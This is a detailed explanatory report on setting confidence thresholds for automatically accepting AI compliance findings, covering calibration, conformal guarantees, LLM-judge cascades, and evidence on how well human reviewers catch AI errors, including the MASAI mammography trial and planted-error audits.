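To measure calibration, an organisation sorts labelled findings into bands by confidence and compares each band's average confidence with the share of its findings that are right. Suppose one band has 600 findings with an average confidence of 95%, of which 90% are right, and a second has 400 with an average confidence of 70%, of which 60% are right. The gaps are 5 and 10 points. The expected calibration error is the average gap weighted by the number of findings in each band, which here is 7 points.

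A common fix is temperature scaling, which moves all scores towards or away from 50%. It converts each score to log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), divides it by the same number, the temperature, and converts it back. A temperature of 2 turns a score of 95% into 81%. The organisation chooses the temperature that best fits its labelled findings. If it has more labels, it can instead use isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the observed accuracy of findings with similar scores, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower value.

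Temperature scaling may improve scores on one task but worsen them on another. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied JEV, a commercial service that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. The best temperature for ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers was 0.65, which made the scores more extreme. For checking facts against evidence, it was 4.45, which made them much less extreme. On new data, scaling improved the fact-checking scores but worsened the scores on both sets of comparisons.

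Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores for a yes-or-no verdict, so the 1,000 most confident findings stay the same and a threshold can't pick out better ones. An organisation that chooses its threshold from labelled results, as described below, can use a badly calibrated score, provided that higher scores usually mean fewer errors. It needs good calibration if it takes the threshold straight from the cost-based limit. With a break-even error rate of 3%, for example, the organisation would accept findings at 97% confidence, which works only if findings with that score are right 97% of the time. Jung and colleagues tried this method with GPT-4 Turbo, using a confidence threshold of 90% to get 90% agreement with people, and reached the target in only 42% of 1,000 trials.

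### The trade-off between automation and error

Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among accepted findings, but it also lowers the automation rate. Researchers call the first rate selective risk and the second coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener developed a formal theory of this trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-Free Selective Classification* (2010). Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the theory to deep neural networks, with a guaranteed error limit, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

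Li and colleagues' results give four points on such a curve. The results cover 4,850 judgements by JEV, of which 3,000 were fact checks and the rest were comparisons of two answers.

| Confidence needed for acceptance | Automation rate | Error rate among accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 48% | 2.2% |
| 0.9 or more | 77% | 5.3% |
| 0.6 or more | 96% | 9.9% |
| Any | 100% | 11.4% |

The true curve is probably better than this, because some of the benchmark's answers were wrong. People rechecked 26 fact checks that both JEV and GPT-6 had apparently failed, and in 24 of them the evidence did not support the benchmark's answer.

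The same threshold can produce different error rates on different tasks. With a threshold of 0.9, the error rate among accepted verdicts was 1.8% on ordinary comparisons and 5.7% on harder ones involving subjects such as mathematics, code and logic. An organisation therefore shouldn't copy a threshold from a vendor or another department.

Multiplying the two rates gives the escaped errors as a share of all findings. At a threshold of 0.9, this is 77% of 5.3%, or about 4%. This share can be tiny for a system that accepts very few findings, even if many of them are wrong, so comparing two systems requires both rates.

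### Choosing the threshold step by step

Jung and colleagues use a procedure that would work for compliance findings with little change:

1. Take a random sample of findings from one tier and have experts label each one right or wrong.
2. Before looking at the results, list the thresholds to try, from the strictest to the loosest.
3. For each threshold, count how many findings it would accept and how many of those are wrong.
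4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate of the accepted findings.
5. Start with the strictest threshold and loosen it until the bound exceeds the error limit. Use the last threshold that passed.

The upper bound accounts for the possibility that the sample has unusually few errors by chance. At 95% confidence, it is the highest true error rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing as few errors as the sample contains. If *n* findings pass the threshold and none are wrong, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 divided by *n*. If some are wrong, statistical software can calculate the bound, usually under the name Clopper–Pearson.

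Suppose that the organisation in the invented example wants at most 1% of its automatically accepted medium findings to be wrong. It labels 1,000 medium findings and gets these results:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 400 | 0 | 0% | 0.75% |
| 0.97 | 600 | 1 | 0.17% | 0.79% |
| 0.95 | 750 | 2 | 0.27% | 0.84% |
| 0.90 | 850 | 4 | 0.47% | 1.07% |
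| 0.80 | 930 | 9 | 0.97% | 1.68% |
| None | 1,000 | 20 | 2.00% | 2.89% |

The organisation chooses a threshold of 0.95. Of its 3,000 medium findings a month, it now automatically accepts about 2,250 and sends the other 750 to people, whose review costs 22,500 currency units. If it still accepts all 6,000 low findings automatically, its overall automation rate falls from 90% to 82.5%.

At a threshold of 0.80, the true error rate could be as high as 1.68%, which is above the limit. Anyone using only the observed error rates would still have chosen 0.80, because its observed rate of 0.97% is just below the limit. Jung and colleagues tested the effect of choosing a threshold this way, using a task in which models picked the better of two summaries. When they set GPT-4 Turbo's threshold from the observed rate alone, its accepted answers reached 90% agreement with people in 47.5% of 1,000 trials.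 Their full method, which uses the upper bound and several models, reached that level in 90.8% of trials and accepted almost as many cases, 56% compared with 58%.

A small sample raises the bound, which can send more findings to human review. The 0.90 threshold in the example may well be safe, but 1,000 labels aren't enough to show it. With 2,000 labels and the same error rates, the bound at that threshold would be about 0.85%, and the organisation could send 300 fewer findings a month to people.

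If the two verdicts have different error limits, each needs its own threshold. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) sets separate thresholds for payments, with one error limit for approving a fraudulent payment and another for blocking a legitimate one. People review the payments that fall between the two thresholds.

### Weighting errors by severity

The procedure above treats all errors in a tier as equally bad. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues developed in *Conformal Risk Control* (2024), can limit the average cost of errors instead. A finding that goes to review counts as no loss, while a wrong finding that the organisation accepts counts as whatever that error costs. *CHOIR* (2026), a study of injuries in car crashes, gives the rule and uses it with errors weighted by severity. In its simplest form, the organisation keeps the loosest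 threshold at which

(total loss in the sample + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ limit,

where *n* is the number of labelled findings and *B* is the largest loss that one finding can cause. In effect, the rule adds one more finding to the sample and assumes the worst about it. It requires future findings to resemble the sample, and the loss from a finding must never fall when the threshold becomes looser.

The earlier caps of 10% for low findings and 1% for medium ones both amount to an average loss of 10 currency units per finding. With the 1,000 medium findings in the table, a threshold of 0.80 lets through nine errors at a cost of 1,000 each. The rule gives (9,000 + 1,000) / 1,001, or 9.99, which is just below the limit of 10, so 0.80 passes, whereas the previous procedure stopped at 0.95. Conformal risk control is looser partly because it averages the loss over all findings, including the ones that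 people review. Its guarantee is also weaker, because it keeps the loss within the limit only on average over many possible samples. The threshold set from an organisation's own sample may lead to a loss above the limit.

Weighting by severity doesn't solve the problem of rare disasters. If one of the "medium" findings could be an under-ranked critical one, *B* is 1,000,000. Even with no errors in the sample, the rule would give about 999 per finding, 100 times the limit. The organisation would need to label about 100,000 findings before it could accept anything. Keeping such findings out of the tier with fixed minimum ranks takes far less work.

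Weights are more useful when errors differ in size but none is ruinous. In Koomullil's data, 45,082 grants worth $13.9 billion shared the one-word description "Education". One wrong label for that description would matter more than thousands of wrong labels on small grants. A compliance team has the same problem if it uses one standard clause in thousands of contracts.

The sample has to suit the way errors are weighted. Koomullil's sample deliberately favoured texts that covered a lot of money. With it, a rule that limited the money under wrong labels to 5% could accept texts worth 80% of the money outside the sample, but a similar rule that limited the *number* of wrong texts could not accept any. Koomullil found that the money-weighted rule stayed within its limits in simulations, but does not claim to have proved that it would in use.

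### A test on human rights cases

Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested automatic acceptance on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The system read the facts of each case and predicted whether the Court had found at least one violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Saka then chose a separate threshold for each prediction, violation or no violation, using upper confidence bounds and a target of 95% accuracy.

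The system accepted 14% of the cases automatically and would have sent the other 86% to a person. It was right on 96.8% of the cases it accepted, so the errors it accepted made up 0.5% of all cases. The Court had found a violation in 89.8% of the cases, so a program that always predicted a violation could have accepted every case with 89.8% accuracy. Saka works at JudicialMind and may have a commercial interest in legal AI, though much of the paper reports ideas that failed.

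These figures are weak evidence about LLMs. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored only 200 of the cases, half with a violation and half without. The 1,000-case test apparently used a much simpler program that measures how often words occur, without understanding the text.

In the 200-case test, Saka also used formulas to combine the LLMs' scores for individual paragraphs. Claude Opus 4.8's average calibration error rose from about 16 points to 46. The formulas assumed that about 90% of cases involve a violation, so a paragraph that the model considered 70% likely to indicate a violation counted as evidence against one. In one case that the applicant won, Claude put the overall chance of a violation at 70%, but one formula combined its paragraph scores into a 12% chance.

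Saka nevertheless presents the combined system as safer, because the errors it accepted made up about 4.5% of all cases, compared with 7.3% for the LLMs alone. But it accepted only about 21% of cases, while the LLMs alone accepted 51% to 59%. Its error rate among accepted cases was therefore higher, at about a fifth compared with 12% to 14% for the LLMs alone.

The thresholds also missed the accuracy target much more often for the rarer outcome, no violation. Saka split the 1,000 cases in half 200 times, chose thresholds on one half and tested them on the other. Accuracy fell below the target in 1.5% of the splits for predictions of a violation and in 46% for predictions of no violation, although a procedure with 95% confidence should rarely fail.

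This is partly because each half contained only about 50 cases without a violation. If a system accepts fewer than 20 findings of some type, a single error puts its error rate for that type above 5%, so some of the failures may have been due to chance in the test half. Saka also searched for the thresholds that accepted the most cases, apparently without correcting for the number tried, which makes a bad threshold more likely to pass by chance.

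One of the paper's bounds is also too low. Saka writes that a sample of 25 cases with no errors allows a true error rate of 7%. At the 95% confidence used elsewhere in the paper, the correct figure is 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or 11.3%. It would take 42 cases without an error to show that the rate is below 7%, and 59 to show that it is below 5%.

### Cascades of AI judges

In a cascade, a cheap model checks every finding first. Findings that fall below its confidence threshold go to a stronger model or a further search for evidence, and only those that remain uncertain go to human review. Most research on cascades concerns AI judges, which are models that assess the output of other models.

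The full method of Jung and colleagues is a cascade of three models. Mistral 7B, a small model, judged each pair of summaries first. If it was not confident enough, the pair went to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 Turbo if GPT-3.5 was not confident enough either. More than half of the accepted judgements came from the two cheaper models. The method guarantees, with 90% confidence, that at least 90% of the accepted judgements would agree with most human judges, assuming that future cases resemble the 500 labelled ones.

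*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) replaces the stronger model with a web search. A model decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If the model is too uncertain, the system searches the web and the model decides again using the results. If it is still too uncertain, the system abstains. On one set of questions, with an error limit of 20%, searching raised the share of verdicts the system could accept from 7% to 82%.

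An error limit of 20% would be far too loose for most compliance work. At a limit of 5%, a score based on token probabilities allowed automatic acceptance of at most 21% of the verdicts from any of the four small models on any set of questions. A second score, trained to predict whether a verdict was right, allowed acceptance of 71% of one model's verdicts on one set, but no more than 2% on the other three.

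Their guarantee also requires that the labelled and future cases be independent draws from the same source, and that the model and the quality of the search results stay the same. When the researchers repeated the searches three months later, most of the web pages had changed, but the error rates stayed within the limits. Another LLM assigned most of the "correct" labels by comparing each answer with a reference answer, so the guarantee covers agreement with that LLM.

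The most important condition is that the thresholds are fixed in advance. In their main results, Badshah and colleagues tried every pair of thresholds and kept the one that accepted the most findings. Average error rates still stayed within the limits, but the proof doesn't cover a pair chosen this way. When they corrected for the search, the acceptance rate fell from 82% to 5%, and from 63% to 1% on an easier set with a 10% limit. They point out that this correction is harsher than necessary, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases. Even so, an organisation can't claim both the proven guarantee and the higher automation rate. Testing thresholds in a fixed order, as Jung and colleagues do, avoids this correction.

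Li and colleagues tested a cascade from JEV to GPT-6 Astra, which costs 277 times as much per judgement. They used two new sets of difficult comparisons and chose a threshold for each from 100 labelled examples. On the remaining 570 comparisons, the cascade was right 90.2% of the time, the same as GPT-6 alone. It sent 74% of them to GPT-6 and cost a quarter less than using GPT-6 for all of them. On easier comparisons in an earlier test, it sent only 25% and saved almost three quarters of the cost.

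This procedure preserves GPT-6's accuracy but doesn't limit the final error rate. Nearly 10% of the verdicts were wrong, and none went to a person for review. A compliance team would also need a threshold for the stronger model. It would have to look for errors that both models make too, because passing a finding to the stronger model can't correct those. In an earlier set of difficult comparisons, GPT-6 repeated 15 of JEV's 75 errors.

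### Where the guarantees break

All of these guarantees assume that future findings resemble the labelled ones. Deng proves that past labels alone can't guarantee today's error rate. Two situations can have identical cases and labels so far, even though the decisions that the system accepts today are all right in one and all wrong in the other. The organisation has the same data in both, so it makes the same decisions and can't work out which situation it is in until the new outcomes arrive.

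Deng solves this by adding an allowance for the age of the labels. If the labels in the medium-tier example are ten weeks old on average, and the organisation assumes that the error rate rises by at most 0.02 percentage points a week, it adds 0.2 points to each bound. The 0.95 threshold now fails, with a bound of 1.04%, so the organisation has to use 0.97, which passes at 0.99% but accepts only 600 findings in 1,000. Someone has to justify the assumed weekly rise, because changes in the confidence scores don't reveal it. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) similarly concludes that some failures show up only when people label new cases, which is one reason to keep checking accepted findings after launch.

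A tier can meet its guarantee overall even if one group of findings within it has many more errors. Li and colleagues also tried GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger model and chose one threshold from a mixture of 64 easy and 32 difficult comparisons. On new comparisons, the cascade was 0.8 points more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone on the easy ones but 4.8 points less accurate on the difficult ones. A compliance team could make the same mistake by choosing one threshold for both short standard contracts and long negotiated ones. Separate thresholds solve this, but each needs its own labelled sample, and the team may never collect enough examples of a rare type of finding.

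The upper bound is also valid only if errors are independent, so it will be too low if 1,000 labelled findings come from only 50 contract templates.

Confident errors are harder to deal with because a threshold accepts them. JEV was easily misled by style. Among its verdicts with at least 0.9 confidence, 1.5% were wrong when the better of two answers was also the more elaborate one, and 7.9% were wrong when the worse answer was more elaborate. Similarly, a supplier with a long, polished policy document might get a confident "compliant" that it doesn't deserve. No threshold could have separated JEV's right answers from its wrong ones when it had to spot false statements in general text without reference material. Its average confidence on that task was 91%, but it agreed with the human labels only 53.5% of the time.

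Even ordinary scores don't always rise with accuracy. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that GPT-4 sometimes agreed with people less often at higher confidence, and they argue that this undermines the guarantee of Jung and colleagues. The problem may be less serious than they suggest, because the guarantee holds even when the scores are partly out of order, as long as the organisation fixes its thresholds in advance and stops at the first one that fails. The procedure may just stop too early and send more findings to people than necessary.

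The link between confidence and accuracy also weakens when a model has to choose among many options, such as which of 20 rules a contract breaks. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a stricter confidence threshold gave lower agreement with people. When one large model chose the best summary, this happened in 14% of comparisons between thresholds with five summaries and 34% with 20. A useless score would give about 50%. The researchers get better results by first making a shortlist that very probably contains the right answer, then accepting a single choice from it only if the model clearly prefers that one. The two steps' chances of error add up, so if each step is right 95% of the time, the guarantee for the final answer is only about 90%.

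## What human reviewers catch and miss

A person reviews all findings below the threshold and all those ranked high or critical. This review makes the high tier safer only if reviewers notice when the AI is wrong. The earlier cost calculation assumed that they correct 70% of wrong findings. In experiments, reviewers have caught from about 20% to more than 80% of errors, depending on their experience and the kind of error.

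### Why people accept wrong answers

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's output when they should question it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research that separates two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a reviewer confirms a false alarm. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a reviewer reads only the three clauses the AI highlighted and misses a problem in a fourth.

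According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of a mistake or think the system's judgement is better than their own. Heavy workloads probably make this worse. In Khan's account, overloaded sanctions analysts rubber-stamped name matches. But the evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists under time pressure did not follow wrong AI advice more often, but their mistakes were larger.

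People also get worse at spotting errors as errors become rarer. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searching cluttered images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A more accurate AI could therefore lower the catch rate, because reviewers would see fewer mistakes. The Parliament Magazine describes an extreme case from 2018, in which a self-driving car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The car had driven itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to stop supervising it, and it alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the collision.

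An LLM's written rationale can make its errors harder for reviewers to catch, because the rationale for a wrong verdict can be as fluent as the rationale for a right one. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which explanations made people rely on AI too much. In other experiments, explanations helped, but only when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone.

Finally, a reviewer may notice an error and lack the authority to act on it. *When Computer Says No* (Clapton, 2024) gives an example that did not involve AI, in which a faulty computer system at Britain's Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 900 people who ran its branches. The Post Office kept trusting the system's records over the people who disputed them. Compliance reviewers face a milder version of the same problem when their manager counts closed cases or they must justify every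 disagreement to a superior.

### Experiments on people checking AI output

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to compliance work. In it, 2,784 American online workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had supplied these figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

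| Error in the AI's answer | Share of workers who caught it |
| --- | --- |
| Misspelt figure, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Real figure from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

The average over the four errors is about 67%, close to the 70% in the cost calculation. Workers were good at comparing two numbers but bad at applying a definition, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. That weakness matters most for compliance, because most findings require a reviewer to apply a rule. Workers also rejected correct answers. One table had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of workers accepted it.

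Beck and colleagues required half of the workers to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These workers let more errors through than the others, but the effect was small, and their overall accuracy was no worse because they also rejected fewer correct answers. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no real difference. Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptical ones, though data on attitudes were available for fewer than half of the workers.

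These reviewers were crowdworkers, and professionals with something at stake may do better. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four used experts on tasks that resembled their real work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and military cadets in 3.9%. Both groups ignored correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* dropped a correct view for wrong AI advice in only 38 of 560 assessments.

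Other experts have done much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
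| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The figures don't predict performance in a clinic, because the AI was wrong far more often than a real system would be and no patient depended on the ratings.

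A smaller experiment compares bad advice with no advice, rather than with good advice. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. A wrong "compliant" verdict from an AI could likewise lead a compliance reviewer to miss a violation they would have found unaided.

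People can also make good answers worse. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4, a 2023 model. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers don't know why the physicians gained so little, but the physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

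Some errors are invisible to anyone who sees one case at a time. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions. Some received advice from an AI that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair, and both groups followed the advice in 55% of cases. This is not very surprising, because a refusal can look reasonable by itself and only appear discriminatory next to a hundred others. A compliance reviewer would have similar trouble noticing that the AI is always too lenient with one supplier.

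There is little comparable evidence on lawyers. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that nobody has assembled the data needed to judge how often legal AI fails, how severely, and how likely people are to catch the failures. It also cites a database of more than 2,293 incidents involving citations of fictitious cases. The people who signed the documents missed these errors, but calculating a catch rate would also require the number of fictitious citations that lawyers removed in time.

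### Teams that skip the expert

A catch rate matters only if someone checks the output. Wright (2026), in *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it*, reports a survey by Enhesa, a company that tracks regulatory changes for businesses. The respondents were sustainability, compliance, safety and legal staff at multinational companies. Among compliance teams, 40% said that they always or often act on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review. An error in guidance on what the rules require can do more damage than a single wrong finding, because a team may apply the same misreading to every case.

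The link Hodge reported between skipped checks and fines apparently comes from the same survey. Wright's headline presents this link as causal, but it is only a correlation. Enhesa sells expert-reviewed regulatory content and AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that unchecked AI is dangerous. The 40% figure is more useful than the comparison of fines because respondents have little reason to exaggerate how often they skip a check.

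### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes a broader case against relying on human review. Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight and argues that they have two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies require of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. The second is that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the agency or the vendor.

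Green's own research supports the first claim. In an experiment summarised in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Green and Chen (2019) gave people files on defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it made them more racially disparate. The EU Policy Lab (2025) similarly concluded from the hiring and lending experiment that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

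The best reply is a field experiment by Grimon and Mills (2025), *Better Together?*, which covered 4,681 cases and randomly gave child protection workers access to an algorithm's predictions while they decided which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the workers did not follow the predictions mechanically. In the researchers' simulations, workers and algorithm together did better than the algorithm alone. However, the trial tested whether the algorithm helped the workers, not whether they caught its mistakes.

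Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm in the first place, and to show by experiment that the planned oversight works before they rely on it. He doesn't propose simply removing the reviewer, which would leave the same flawed algorithm with no check. The Parliament Magazine has published a similar call for the EU AI Act to require tests of human oversight. This demand is sensible for a tiered system too, because "a person confirms every serious finding" can be true however many errors get through. If reviewers check 1,000 findings and catch 70% of the errors, six errors remain when 2% of the findings are wrong, and 60 remain when 20% are wrong.

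### A randomised trial of dividing attention by AI rank

The best test of giving more human review to high-ranked cases comes from breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women in southwest Sweden to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI, which is standard practice there.

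In the other group, software trained on more than 200,000 examinations gave each woman's examination a risk score from 1 to 10 (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. All the radiologists could see the scores. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images unmarked and then looked at the areas the software had marked as suspicious. Their instructions were to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false. Only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read alone.

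The results in the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The counts of missed cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. An interval cancer is one doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due.

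| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than in the control group. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate at most 20% higher than the control group's. The observed rate was 12% lower (95% confidence interval: 35% lower to 18% higher), so the trial met its limit but did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

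Lång and colleagues made automation bias part of the design. They expected that seeing the score would make radiologists more alert to high-risk images and less likely to recall healthy women with low-risk ones. This seems to have worked, since the radiologists found more cancers without a rise in false alarms. The researchers warn that reliance on the software could grow over time and become harmful.

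The main obstacle to applying this result to automatic acceptance is that every image still had a human reader. MASAI compared one reader with two, whereas a tiered compliance system compares one reader with none. An interim analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group gives some idea of the difference:

| AI risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 |
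| 8 or 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 |

If the clinic had automatically accepted scores of 1 to 7, it would have avoided about two thirds of the remaining readings and missed six of the 244 cancers. Accepting scores up to 9 would have missed 36, or 15%. About a quarter of the recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 were due to symptoms the women had reported themselves, such as a lump. Some of the women with missed cancers might therefore have seen a doctor anyway. The radiologist could take reported symptoms into account, while the software had only the images. A compliance reviewer who knows that a supplier had a data breach last year has a similar advantage over an AI that reads only the contract.

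MASAI also took place at a single reading centre, with one brand of software and mostly experienced radiologists. It tested the risk score and the marks together, so its results can't separate their effects. Some of the extra cancers found were early ones that might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths. Its great strength was the follow-up, because most missed cancers are eventually diagnosed. A defective contract clause may never be noticed, so an organisation repeating the trial with its own findings would have to go back and search for missed violations.

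### Designs that raise the catch rate

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer has the best evidence behind it. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. The public and the cadets in *What is Human in Judgment?* also committed to an answer first, which may be one reason they rarely followed wrong advice. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar design in an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This was found to be better than ordinary double reading.

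The drawback is that the reviewer has to do the whole job, so the AI saves no time. That may be acceptable for the 1,000 critical and high findings in the invented example. An organisation that can't spare the time could hide the AI's answer on a random tenth of them, which would also show how often reviewers reach the AI's verdict independently. Regular unaided work might also preserve reviewers' skills. In a Polish study that Sánchez describes, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards, although other changes over those months could explain the drop.

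Showing evidence instead of a confidence score should help when the evidence makes the verdict quick to check. A reviewer can compare a quoted clause with the rule in a minute, but a page of argument takes longer to check, and the reviewer may accept it without doing so. Highlighted passages also draw attention away from the rest of the document, as the AI prompts probably did for the British screening readers. An AI can't quote a missing clause, so for findings that something is present or absent, the screen should also list the sections the AI searched. The reviewer can then look in the others.

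Training seems to be a weaker safeguard. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

There is less direct evidence for capping caseloads. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had less time, while the pathology study found that errors under time pressure were larger but not more frequent. The arithmetic is a better argument. In the invented example, people review 1,000 critical and high findings and 750 medium ones a month. At 20 minutes each, that is 583 hours, or the work of about four people. If the organisation employs two, reviews will average ten minutes, even if its policy requires longer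 ones. A cap makes the shortage visible, provided that the excess findings wait in the queue and aren't moved to automatic acceptance.

It also helps to make confirming a finding as much work as rejecting it. If reviewers must explain a rejection but can confirm with one click, they have an incentive to confirm. Beck and colleagues' result suggests that the effect is modest, but it is easy to fix. For example, the software could ask for the relevant clause number in both cases.

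### A second reviewer for critical findings

Two reviewers who each catch 70% of errors would together catch 91% if their misses were independent. In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each reviewer catches 95% of easy errors and 45% of hard ones, and half of the errors are easy and half are hard. Each reviewer still catches 70% overall, but the pair catches only about 85%.

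Even so, the second review is worth its price for critical findings. It raises the catch rate by about 15 percentage points and costs 30 currency units. If an error costs 1,000,000, the review pays off whenever the AI is wrong on more than about one critical finding in 5,000. For high findings, where an error costs 30,000, the threshold is about one in 150. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. The control group's readers found about five per 1,000 in total.

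The second reviewer should work without seeing the first one's verdict. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. A colleague's wrong verdict may therefore mislead a reviewer as much as a wrong answer from the AI. If the two reviewers disagree, a third person has to decide, or the reviewers have to meet and settle it together.

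### Telling a careful reviewer from an inattentive one

Managers often judge reviewers by how often they overrule the AI, but this figure says very little when the AI is usually right. Suppose that two people each review 1,000 findings, of which ten are wrong:

| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong findings corrected (of 10) | 9 | 1 |
| Right findings changed by mistake (of 990) | 1 | 9 |
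| Findings left as the AI had them (of 1,000) | 990 | 990 |

How often a reviewer agrees with the AI is a poor guide to how many errors they miss. Two reviewers can both agree with it 99% of the time, yet one leaves a single error in place and the other leaves nine. Time spent is not much better. Workers in a study by Beck and colleagues took an average of 55 seconds per table whether they judged it correctly or not.

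The solution is to plant errors. The organisation takes findings whose correct answer it knows, changes the verdict or rank, and puts them in the ordinary queue. If it plants 20 for each reviewer, the careful one should catch about 18 and the inattentive one about two. Airport software similarly adds fictional weapons to the X-ray images that security staff watch.

Twenty planted errors are enough to tell these two people apart, but not to measure a catch rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 could have a true rate from 46% to 88%. About 80 planted errors would narrow this to roughly ten points either way, so it makes sense to pool a whole team's results before using the figure in a cost calculation. With ten reviewers, planting 20 errors each over six months adds about 33 reviews a month, which cost only 1,000 currency units.

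A team can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones it misses. If it catches 70% of the planted errors and corrects 14 real ones in a month, there were probably about 20 real ones, and about six are still in the records.

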